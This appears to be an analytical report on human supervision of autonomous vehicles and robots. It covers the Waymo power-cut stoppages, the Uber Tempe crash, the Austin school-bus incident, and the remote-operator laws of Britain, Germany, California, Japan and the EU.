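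A large team of remote assistants can handle requests that arrive independently. If each of 3,000 cars independently needed help 1% of the time, about 30 would need it at any moment and the number would hardly ever exceed 50, so 70 assistants would be plenty. This calculation fails when the requests have a common cause. If a tenth of the cars met the same problem within a few minutes, the 70 assistants would receive 300 requests. A faulty update could overload the care home's contractor in the same way, by making robots in dozens of homes hesitate at every laundry trolley on the same night.

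### The San Francisco power cut

The backlog of requests at dark traffic signals on 20 December 2025 had a common cause of this kind, a substation fire that cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The requests caused little trouble when the fleet was small, but they helped cause congestion once it had grown.

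*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials at a city hearing in March 2026 cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That may overstate the number of cars, because one car can stop several times. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the state regulator in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". SFCTA counts at least three, but one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

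It is less clear how long the cars' requests waited. Waymo's representatives declined to tell the hearing how long stalled cars had obstructed traffic. They also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to vehicles, although the company had published its worldwide figures two weeks earlier. The longest documented wait was on the hotline for emergency services. City staff called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The cars' own requests went through a separate channel, so the hold time shows how overloaded Waymo's operation was but not how long a car at a junction waited.

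A staff shortage may not explain all of the delay. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral. For example, a car waiting for an answer could block others, which would then ask for help too. He also suggests that assistants may have replied but the cars rejected their advice as unsafe, in which case more staff would have helped little.

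During the outage, Waymo suspended its service, directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. Since then, it has given hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Most importantly, the company can now send word of a regional outage to its whole fleet, so that cars don't need to request help at traffic lights that have lost power.

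This last change shortens the queue by removing a human check when the streets are most unusual. It may still be the right decision, because a car stuck in a junction is a danger too. But Waymo's account doesn't separate the dark signals its cars crossed alone from those they crossed with a person's confirmation. A message about dark signals also doesn't help with an earthquake or a flood, which would raise different questions in every car at once. Waymo wouldn't tell the hearing when it would increase its capacity to respond. California requires operators to have enough capacity for peak demand, which addresses this problem more directly than a fixed ratio of cars to staff would.

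The right number also depends on what a robot can safely do while it waits for help. If a fire alarm goes off in the care home, a dozen laundry robots can park against the wall and wait half an hour for a supervisor. A robot holding up a resident needs someone within seconds, so during that task it needs a staff member in the building who isn't supervising anything else.

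## Does a human supervisor make robots safer?

Human supervisors prevent some accidents, but their job gets harder as the machine gets better, because a supervisor whose machine rarely fails has little to watch and little practice in handling failures. Assigning one staff member to each robot means that no robot has to wait for attention, but that person still has to notice when something goes wrong and know what to do.

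### Why good automation is hard to supervise

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why, using examples from automated industrial plants and aircraft. Designers who consider the human operator unreliable automate everything they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to watch for these events, which leaves the question of who will notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

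Operators also stop checking a system that has worked well for a long time. Psychologists call the tendency to go along with a usually reliable machine *automation bias*. The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* says that professional pilots in flight simulators made errors in about 55% of cases even though they had the information to catch the problem. It doesn't identify the study, so the figure is only an illustration. Bainbridge saw a more basic difficulty, which is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person can, and then asks a person to check those decisions.

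To take over, a supervisor needs an up-to-date understanding of the situation, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information. Watching continuously doesn't fully solve this, since the drone pilots still lost awareness when their fleets were larger.

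Finally, operators lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be out of practice, and has to take over just when something unusual is going wrong. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had learned by running them manually, and that the next generation would lack those skills. The same could happen in the care home. Nurses who have walked hundreds of residents to the bathroom can often tell when one is about to fall, a skill that nurses hired after the robot took over that job may never learn.

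Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it's too late. But she didn't think training was enough for failures that develop within a few seconds, which need a reliable automatic response. She argued that nobody should build a plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. The same reasoning applies to most robots that move near people, since a fall or a collision takes only a second or two.

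### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time an automated vehicle had killed a pedestrian. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software, with safety driver Rafaela Vasquez behind the wheel.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what Uber expected of its safety drivers. They had to watch both the road and the software, keep their hands just off the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. They also had to report unusual events on a tablet. A second employee in the passenger seat had done the reporting until Uber removed that position about five months before the crash. The company said the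 tablet made the task simple enough for one person, and the change allowed it to run more cars.

Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training and had travelled this route 73 times with the software driving. That night she put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, and her account streamed a television show for the whole trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds.

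| Seconds before impact | Car | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Is travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Is looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside its path | Is looking down |
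| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in its lane; plans to steer around her | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Is looking down |
| 1 | Is still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Is looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts steering left |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

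Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions, which showed that she was crossing the road. Uber had introduced the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. If the software calculated after the delay that its maximum permitted braking couldn't prevent a collision, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact. It relied on the safety driver to do that, but did not alert her when the delay began.

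The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak oversight of drivers and its lack of measures against their complacency. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber's cameras recorded its drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company's reviews caught 18 drivers breaking its phone ban. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

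Overtrust is a more plausible explanation for this case than the half-hour limit on attention, because Vasquez had put the phone in place before the drive began. After 73 trips, watching the road may have seemed unnecessary. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, though it also called one of her long glances deliberate.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. This suggests that a distracted supervisor can still be useful if the machine detects the problem early enough. On Mill Avenue, the software registered the emergency so late that even an immediate alert would have given her only 1.2 seconds.

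Automatic braking would probably have been a better safeguard. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which shut off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and their braking commands could conflict. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With no action from the driver, its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. These results come from the manufacturer and assume the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided it or slowed significantly.

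Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, Volvo's emergency braking switched on and a top speed of 25 mph (40 km/h). A new camera system alerted both the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. Because Uber made these changes together, later results could not show how much the second person or the camera contributed to safety.

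Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. In 2019 an Arizona county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, Wamsley reports in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme, according to Meyer (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to The Independent. Her offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. It is harder to say whether she was a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she could barely control, because she had a working brake and was watching television.

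### The school bus in Austin

Vasquez's job was to notice danger without any prompting, whereas a Waymo remote assistant waits for a car to ask.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a failure of human supervision in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. A Waymo with nobody inside, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop, as Texas law requires. It then sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo moved. There was no crash.

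The car had therefore done the right thing until a person intervened. It's not yet clear why the assistant gave the wrong answer. The NTSB hasn't determined a probable cause, and Engadget's *NTSB will investigate why Waymo's robotaxis are illegally passing school buses* says the final report could take 12 to 24 months. The prompt may have been confusing because it combined two questions, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. Seeing other cars drive past may also have misled the assistant.

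The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The NTSB didn't mention a licence in its account, but it reported that the assistant was in the United States, so this incident isn't evidence against Waymo's use of overseas staff. The stop arms were still out when the car moved, so a delay of a fraction of a second is an unlikely explanation.

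This was one of many such incidents. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo issued a software recall for 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 and said it had finished installing the fix in November. The January incident happened after that, as did another on 25 March that the NTSB has added to its investigation, according to Talk1370. On 9 November 2026 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, began examining whether the fix was adequate, because most of the violations occurred after it. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March.

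The NTSB's preliminary report describes a remote assistant's answer only for the 12 January case. If other cars passed buses because their software wrongly classified the situation as safe, nothing would have prompted them to send a question, and better-trained assistants would not have prevented the violations.

Assistance on request can't catch an error that the machine doesn't detect, as the Uber crash shows. Uber's software tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds and kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's path, so a remote assistance team would have received no request during that time. Once the software registered the emergency, only 1.2 seconds were left, too little time for a distant person to read a question and answer it.

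### Can a robot reject bad advice?

Zoox assured Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo said more cautiously that its software "can also reject" suggestions.

The claim is plausible when the car can check the advice against its own measurements. If an assistant says the lane is clear but the car's sensors detect a person in it, the car can stay where it is. In Austin, the danger depended on what the bus's lights and stop arms meant. The lane was open, at least until a child stepped into it, so a check for obstacles would have let the car proceed. The car also couldn't check the answer against the status of the signals, because that was what it had asked about.

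It could, however, have weighed the answer against its own estimate. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are active at p, and assistants answer this kind of question wrongly with probability e. After the assistant says "No", the remaining chance that the signals are active is:

p × e / (p × e + (1 − p) × (1 − e))

If p is 50% and assistants are wrong 2% of the time, the remaining chance is 2%. If p is 90%, it is about 16%, even though the assistant is just as reliable. That risk is far too high beside a bus picking up children, so the car should wait or ask a second person.

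These numbers are invented. The NTSB's preliminary report doesn't give a confidence level for Waymo's software, and Markey's report doesn't give error rates for remote assistants. The formula also assumes that the software and the assistant make mistakes independently. If the same poor camera image misleads both, the assistant's answer is weaker evidence than the formula indicates.

A simpler safeguard would be to let one assistant tell a car to keep waiting at a possible school bus, but require two to agree before it drives past. Traffic behind the car would sometimes wait longer unnecessarily, though drivers already have to wait for school buses. Waymo could also split the prompt into separate questions about the vehicle and its lights, which would make a wrong "No" less ambiguous and perhaps less likely.

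### How much harm do supervisors prevent?

Uber's records contain some evidence that safety drivers help. From September 2016 to March 2018, its test vehicles had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, not counting Herzberg's death. In one, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the safety driver took over, steered away and hit a parked car. That was probably better than a head-on collision, although it's unclear what the software would have done on its own.

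Uber's test cars also provide indirect evidence that human supervisors make robots safer. The software did not treat crossing the road as a likely goal for pedestrians outside a crosswalk, but safety drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had driven that Tempe route about 50,000 times. None of the 37 earlier incidents involved a car hitting a pedestrian. Attentive drivers are probably part of the reason, but the software could sometimes predict a crossing from a pedestrian's speed, and people also tend to get out of the way of cars.

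Better data could separate these explanations. After taking over, Uber's drivers could mark the event on a tablet as "critical" if it had been potentially hazardous. A company could replay each critical takeover in a simulator to estimate whether the car would have crashed if the driver hadn't intervened. It would also need to count crashes caused by takeovers, because a startled driver can make things worse.

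The most useful figures on remote assistance would be how often assistants answer wrongly and how often a car should have asked for help but didn't. The seven companies that Markey questioned refused to tell him even how often their assistants intervene. The number of missed requests is harder to obtain, because a car that doesn't recognise a problem creates no record of needing help and someone else has to notice. In Austin, the school district reported the violations, and the bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms.

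Remote staff can also help after a crash. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but hit a child, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. This was valuable because the car had no driver on board, but it did not prevent the collision.

Comparing the crash rates of cars with and without safety drivers could be misleading. Companies generally use safety drivers while their software is immature and remove them once it improves. The supervised cars might therefore crash more often even if the drivers were preventing many accidents. A fairer comparison would use the same software on the same streets, with and without a person behind the wheel. Companies that remove their safety drivers gradually could collect this data, but serious crashes are rare, so detecting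 a difference in them would take a lot of driving.

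## Whom does the law put in charge of a driverless vehicle?

After the Uber crash, prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel. A robotaxi has no driver, so a legislature that permits one has to reassign the driver's duties, such as obeying traffic rules, talking to the police, moving the car after a breakdown and paying fines. Lawmakers have assigned these duties in more detail for road vehicles than for most other AI-controlled machines, but they disagree about how to divide them between a company and a particular person.

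### Britain: one body for the driving, another for the journey

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally with nobody monitoring or controlling it. Each authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, probably its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle breaks a traffic rule, the regulator can sanction that entity. The entity must also appoint a manager responsible for giving regulators the information they need.

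Some vehicles will drive themselves for only part of a journey, for example on motorways. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is a *user-in-charge*. She can't be prosecuted for how the car drives and doesn't have to watch the road. But she must stay awake, fit to drive and off her phone, because the car may signal her to take over, and she is still responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seatbelts. This job is more realistic than Vasquez's, since a user-in-charge isn't expected to spot pedestrians, but Bainbridge's worry about sudden handovers still applies.

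If a vehicle travels without such a person, a *licensed no-user-in-charge operator* must oversee the journey. The government's explanatory notes compare this role to that of a bus operator. According to section 12 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the licensing rules should give the operator "general responsibility for the detection of, and response to, problems" during the journey. The operator must also be of good repute, financially sound and competent.

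The word "detection" could matter because Waymo's remote assistants help only when a car sends a request. A British operator responsible for detecting problems would find it harder to excuse itself by saying that the car sent none. But section 12 only sets an objective for regulations, and ministers must pursue it only as far as they consider reasonably practicable. The section doesn't specify how many people must watch, or how closely.

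Much of the Act still depends on regulations of this kind. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) gives the position on 28 July 2026:

| Part of the regime | Position |
|---|---|
| Permits for automated taxi and bus services | In force since 15 May 2026 |
| Ban on marketing unauthorised vehicles as "self-driving", "driverless" and the like | Takes effect on 7 January 2027 |
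| Statement of Safety Principles, the standard for judging whether a vehicle is safe enough | Draft published; consultation open from 17 June to 9 September 2026 |
| Authorisation, type approval, data collection, cyber security, enforcement and incident investigation | Call for evidence closed on 5 March 2026; no government response yet |

Two other consultations had already led to the permit rules and the marketing ban by then. The safety principles matter most, because the government can't authorise any vehicle until they take effect. So in July, Britain had a detailed description of the authorised self-driving entity but no way to appoint one. Passenger services may come first, since applications for a pilot scheme opened on 22 May and the first services were due later in the year.

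### Germany: a person who can switch the car off

Germany insists on a human being. Its Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, allows vehicles to run without a driver in approved areas, provided that each has a *technical supervisor*. This must be a natural person, who can deactivate the vehicle's autonomous function and approve manoeuvres from outside. The supervisor has four duties:

1. Assess a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes when it can't continue by itself, and approve it if the data are good enough and it wouldn't endanger traffic.
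2. Deactivate the autonomous function without delay when the vehicle signals that this is necessary.
3. Evaluate the vehicle's signals about its own condition and take any measures they call for.
4. Contact the passengers immediately if the vehicle has put itself into a minimal risk condition, and do what road safety requires.

The fourth duty could have helped the passengers stranded on Wuhan's ring road. The Act also defines the minimal risk condition as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on, so a car that stops in a middle lane meets this definition only if it couldn't reach anywhere safer.

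The first two duties begin with a signal from the vehicle, and in practice the others do too. A German supervisor therefore doesn't have to watch the road continuously, and the Act sets no maximum number of vehicles per person. As with Waymo's system, the supervisor may not learn of a problem that the software misses.

The Act partly makes up for this with requirements for the vehicle. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and, if it would endanger people, refuse it and enter a minimal risk condition. It must also enter this condition if the radio link to the supervisor breaks. German law therefore requires the ability to reject bad advice, which Waymo and Zoox say their cars have.

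The *keeper*, typically the transport company that runs the vehicle, must maintain the vehicle's systems, ensure compliance with traffic rules that aren't addressed to a driver, and make sure somebody carries out the supervisor's tasks. It can hire a contractor for this but remains responsible for seeing that the work gets done.

Requiring a named person has an advantage over the British design because somebody always has clear authority to stop the vehicle. But that person could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a software fault because she approved a manoeuvre from a camera image. The condition that the data must be good enough gives her some protection, provided she feels able to refuse when a queue of other vehicles is waiting.

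### California: driving and advising

California regulates two kinds of remote staff. On 28 April 2026 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted autonomous vehicle rules that it calls the most comprehensive in the United States, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The January draft of the rules, California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), distinguishes a *remote driver*, who does some or all of the driving in real time, from a *remote assistant*, who only gives the vehicle information, advice or a new goal. The DMV reworded both definitions after companies complained that they didn't match industry standards, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026).

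The draft sets much stricter qualifications for remote drivers than for remote assistants. A remote driver needs a permit from the DMV and must have held the right class of licence for the vehicle for at least three years. She must also have a nearly clean driving record, with no at-fault crash that injured or killed someone and no conviction for drink- or drug-driving in the past ten years. A remote assistant needs "a valid driver's license", with no country of issue specified, and training for each type of request she handles. The draft appears to drop an individual permit for assistants, although the April announcement refers to permitting requirements for both roles. The adopted rules apply the same requirements to commercial services as to tests (California DMV, section 228.06).

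The roles are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Under the draft, an assistant must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. She can therefore leave the car standing in a traffic lane but can't steer it out. That is a lot of power for an adviser, though it is useful if she sees a danger that the software has missed.

Since 1 July 2026, the rules have also required each company to run a dedicated telephone line for the emergency services, which a remote human operator must answer within 30 seconds, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Each car also needs a two-way voice link so that a firefighter beside it can speak to someone. The 30-second limit would prohibit a wait like the 53-minute one during San Francisco's power cut, but it applies only to answering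 the call and sets no deadline for moving the car.

Emergency officials can also declare an exclusion zone around a fire or a crash by sending the company a *geofencing message*. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. Here too, the time limit applies to the company's instruction, so a car stuck behind a fire engine may take longer to get out. The DMV originally defined the zone as an area where driverless vehicles may not operate, but changed this after objections that it went further than the statute. Its April announcement still describes entry as forbidden and warns that violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension.

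An exclusion zone only works if the message reaches the cars, which may be difficult in an outage like San Francisco's.

Police officers can now send the manufacturer a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" when one of its cars commits a moving violation. The DMV's announcement mentions no fine for this. The department has stronger powers over permits and can limit a company's fleet size, how fast its cars drive, or where and in what weather they operate.

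### What SB 1246 adds

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246, which becomes operative on 1 July 2028. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), remote drivers will have to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California for the type of vehicle they drive.

Companies will also need *local incident technicians*, whom they must send to the scene immediately after a crash, a serious obstruction or a request from the emergency services. The technician must be able to move the car by hand or tow it. In a fleetwide failure, the company must tell local authorities where its vehicles are and what condition they are in, and send technicians to any it can't recover remotely. This responds directly to nights like the one in San Francisco when people had to retrieve stalled Waymo cars by hand.

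The law doesn't yet set a deadline for technicians to arrive, but the DMV must publish guidelines on reasonable response times by July 2028. An earlier version gave technicians ten minutes, which Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticized for ignoring distance and traffic. The June version also required any contractor providing technicians to employ at least 50 of them. Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), an analysis for legislators, called this requirement seemingly arbitrary because a small towing firm nearby might arrive sooner.

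Legislators also dropped an earlier requirement for one remote driver or assistant for every three vehicles. A fleet of 3,000 would have needed 1,000 people on duty, whereas Waymo reported about 70 worldwide. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected that the ratio ignored how often cars need help and treated remote driving and remote assistance alike, though they are very different jobs. That seems right, since the same ratio could require more people than needed on an ordinary day and too few during an outage.

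The enacted law requires "communications capacity" for the maximum number of remote sessions that may run at once. It is unclear whether this includes staff, since a company might have a thousand open channels and only 70 people to use them. If the state wants enough staff as well as enough bandwidth, regulators may need to specify that before 2028.

The largest penalty, up to $10,000 per vehicle, is for blocking emergency services for more than 30 minutes. The 30 minutes begin when officials ask for a technician, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which puts the maximum for other violations at $5,000. Cities and counties can sue for the penalties, but violations aren't crimes.

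Thirty minutes is a long time to hold up an ambulance, and a 25-minute delay would not reach the threshold for a fine. During the power cut, a Waymo delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, which might have led to a fine if an official had asked for a technician in the first ten. A $10,000 fine is small for a company of Waymo's size, so the prospect of losing a permit is probably a stronger incentive.

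### The assistants in the Philippines

The most heated dispute over remote staff is about Waymo's assistants in the Philippines. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that about half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas, where the company requires a local driving licence but not an American one. None of the other six companies the office questioned uses overseas assistants.

Markey's office makes two objections besides the longer signal delay. One is that a foreign licence doesn't show knowledge of American traffic rules. But the wrong answer in Austin came from an assistant in Michigan, and a licence is only a rough test of competence. Training assistants on the questions cars send them, and checking their answers, would probably be a better test.

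The other objection, about security and privacy, is that foreign laws may govern an overseas office instead of American rules on data protection and cyber security. This objection is harder to address with training. Remote assistants see camera images of streets and people, and someone who hacked their systems might be able to send false advice to cars. An office in Michigan could be hacked too, but American authorities could inspect it and question its staff more easily.

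According to Markey's office, Waymo replied that network infrastructure matters more than physical distance. Waymo also argues, as it does for all its assistants, that they only advise and its software can reject their suggestions, but the Austin incident weakens that defence.

SB 1246 probably won't settle the matter. An earlier version of the bill would have required remote drivers, assistants and technicians to be in the United States and hold a California licence, according to the office of Senator Cortese, its author. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* shows that the version sent to the governor applied the location rule only to remote drivers. Waymo says its staff in the Philippines don't drive, which would let them stay there. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can drive at low speed, but it doesn't use anyone overseas.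 The rule may therefore not require anyone at the seven companies to move.

A court would probably decide that the legislature didn't mean the location rule to cover assistants, because the legislature considered including them and then removed them. The DMV's draft also defines assistants separately from remote drivers, as people who give information or advice. But the draft could support a wider reading, because it defines a remote driver as someone who performs "part or all" of the driving task and counts recognising and classifying objects as part of that task. An assistant who tells a car whether a school bus has its signals on is arguably doing that.

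### The federal government

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle safety, while states license drivers and set traffic rules. Remote staff do not clearly fall under either. Senator Markey's office found no federal standards for their qualifications, response times or location. In a letter of 31 March, the senator urged the federal regulator, NHTSA, to investigate the companies' remote operations (Markey, 2026).

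NHTSA has instead focused on the vehicles. In a letter to developers on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders". Cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. It told developers to fix the problem immediately, summoned them to meetings by the end of the month and said it would keep using its enforcement powers.

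The letter doesn't mention remote assistants. NHTSA treats the failures as shortcomings of the vehicle, which puts the burden on the developer, who can change the software in every car. That makes sense when a car doesn't recognise a fire, but it is less helpful when a car has already stopped in front of an ambulance and somebody has to move it. California's rules address that situation.

More federal rules may follow. In July the agency was developing performance standards for automated vehicles and drafting its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*. The Department of Transportation published a national strategy on 3 September, but it creates no binding obligations. A bill introduced in the House in August would require a 24-hour emergency hotline and a federal rule within two years on how driverless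 cars must support emergency crews, but Legal 500 considers it unlikely to advance in this Congress. For now, a robotaxi company's duties towards a fire crew depend largely on state law.

### Japan: somebody has to go to the scene

Japan had a rule about attending the scene well before California did. Amendments to its Road Traffic Act that took effect in April 2023 allow driverless services with a permit from the prefectural public safety commission, which oversees the prefecture's police. The permit holder must appoint a supervisor, who either rides in the vehicle or works at a remote site with monitoring equipment.

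In Japan, a remote supervisor must keep checking that the monitoring equipment works, and must immediately take steps to end the vehicle's automated operation if it doesn't. This avoids a problem Bainbridge described, in which a person relies on an alarm that has failed. After an accident, the supervisor must alert the fire service and send a designated worker to the scene, and the police must also be told. The supervisor thus combines parts of two jobs that California separates, the remote assistant and the dispatcher of local technicians.

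The table compares the five systems. Britain's row describes the Act as it should work once it is fully in force, and California's includes SB 1246.

| | Who drives in law | Who watches | Who must come to the scene | Who pays the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The authorised self-driving entity answers for the driving | The licensed operator, if no responsible person is aboard | Up to the licensing rules; the operator must respond to problems | The entity or the operator, each for its own duties |
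| Germany | Nobody; the vehicle needs no driver | The technical supervisor, mainly when the vehicle signals | Not among the supervisor's four duties | Whoever breached a duty: keeper, supervisor or manufacturer |
| California | The software; the manufacturer receives the police notice | Remote assistants or remote drivers | A local incident technician, from July 2028 | The manufacturer |
| US federal rules | Left to the states | Nobody specified | Nobody specified | The manufacturer, for breaches of vehicle safety law |
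| Japan | Nobody; the permit holder runs the service | A supervisor, aboard or remote | A designated worker, after an accident | Mainly the permit holder, which can also lose its permit |

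## Who supervises robots in workplaces, public places and homes?

Outside road traffic, the law seldom specifies who must supervise a robot. Warehouse robots, delivery robots and household humanoids come mainly under product safety law, which regulates what manufacturers may sell. It can require a robot to have a stop button and a camera link, but it usually leaves the buyer to find someone to use them.

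### The supervisor in Europe's Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, is an exception because it defines a supervisor's role. It applies from 20 January 2027.

Annex III of the regulation deals with *autonomous mobile machinery*, meaning mobile machines that can perform their essential safety functions without an operator constantly involved. The person responsible for supervising such a machine uses a *supervisory function*, a device that sends the supervisor information and alerts and lets them give a few orders from a distance. Under the annex, a driver is instead responsible for the machine's movement and may steer it by remote control.

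| | What the annex requires | In the care home |
|---|---|---|
| View | A complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and position, with alerts about present or impending danger | The operator would have to see the resident on the robot's arm as well as the trolley |
| Commands | Only stop, start, or move to a safe position and state | She could not choose a new route |
| Conditions for a command | She can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices work | She could not restart the robot from a frozen camera image |
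| Loss of supervision | The machine must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is inactive | The robot could not patrol if the contractor's system was switched off |

Being able to move to a safe state is useful for a humanoid, which may fall over if someone cuts its power. But the short list of commands would rule out much of what remote assistants do now. Permission to go round a trolley might count as a start command, but advice on which way to go would not. If the operator steered the robot herself, she would probably count as a driver. The robot would then need a device that stops it when no valid signal arrives within a set time, much like the watchdog timers described earlier.

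Read literally, the conditions apply to the stop command too. A supervisor whose camera failed could then not halt the robot, even though the failure would be a good reason to halt it. The annex reduces this problem by requiring the machine's control system to perform the safety functions itself, even when a supervisor is giving orders. The machine must also either work in an enclosed, guarded zone or detect people, animals and obstacles nearby. It must do both if the risk assessment shows a need.

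Two other phrases weaken the rules. A machine needs a supervisory function only "where relevant". The definition also describes the surveillance as "non permanent", so the function has to be active but nobody has to be looking at the screen. The annex also sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise.

These requirements apply to the machine's design. They help a supervisor to get enough information and to act in time, two of the four conditions a supervisor has to meet. They don't require the care home to appoint a supervisor, train her or authorise her to stop the robot. Member states may add their own rules to protect people who use machines, as long as they don't require changes that conflict with the regulation.

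### The AI Act's duties, and a gap for machinery

The EU's 2024 AI Act covers the buyer as well as the provider. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it may present a risk. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Together, the two articles would give a robot's supervisor the tools and authority to oversee it.

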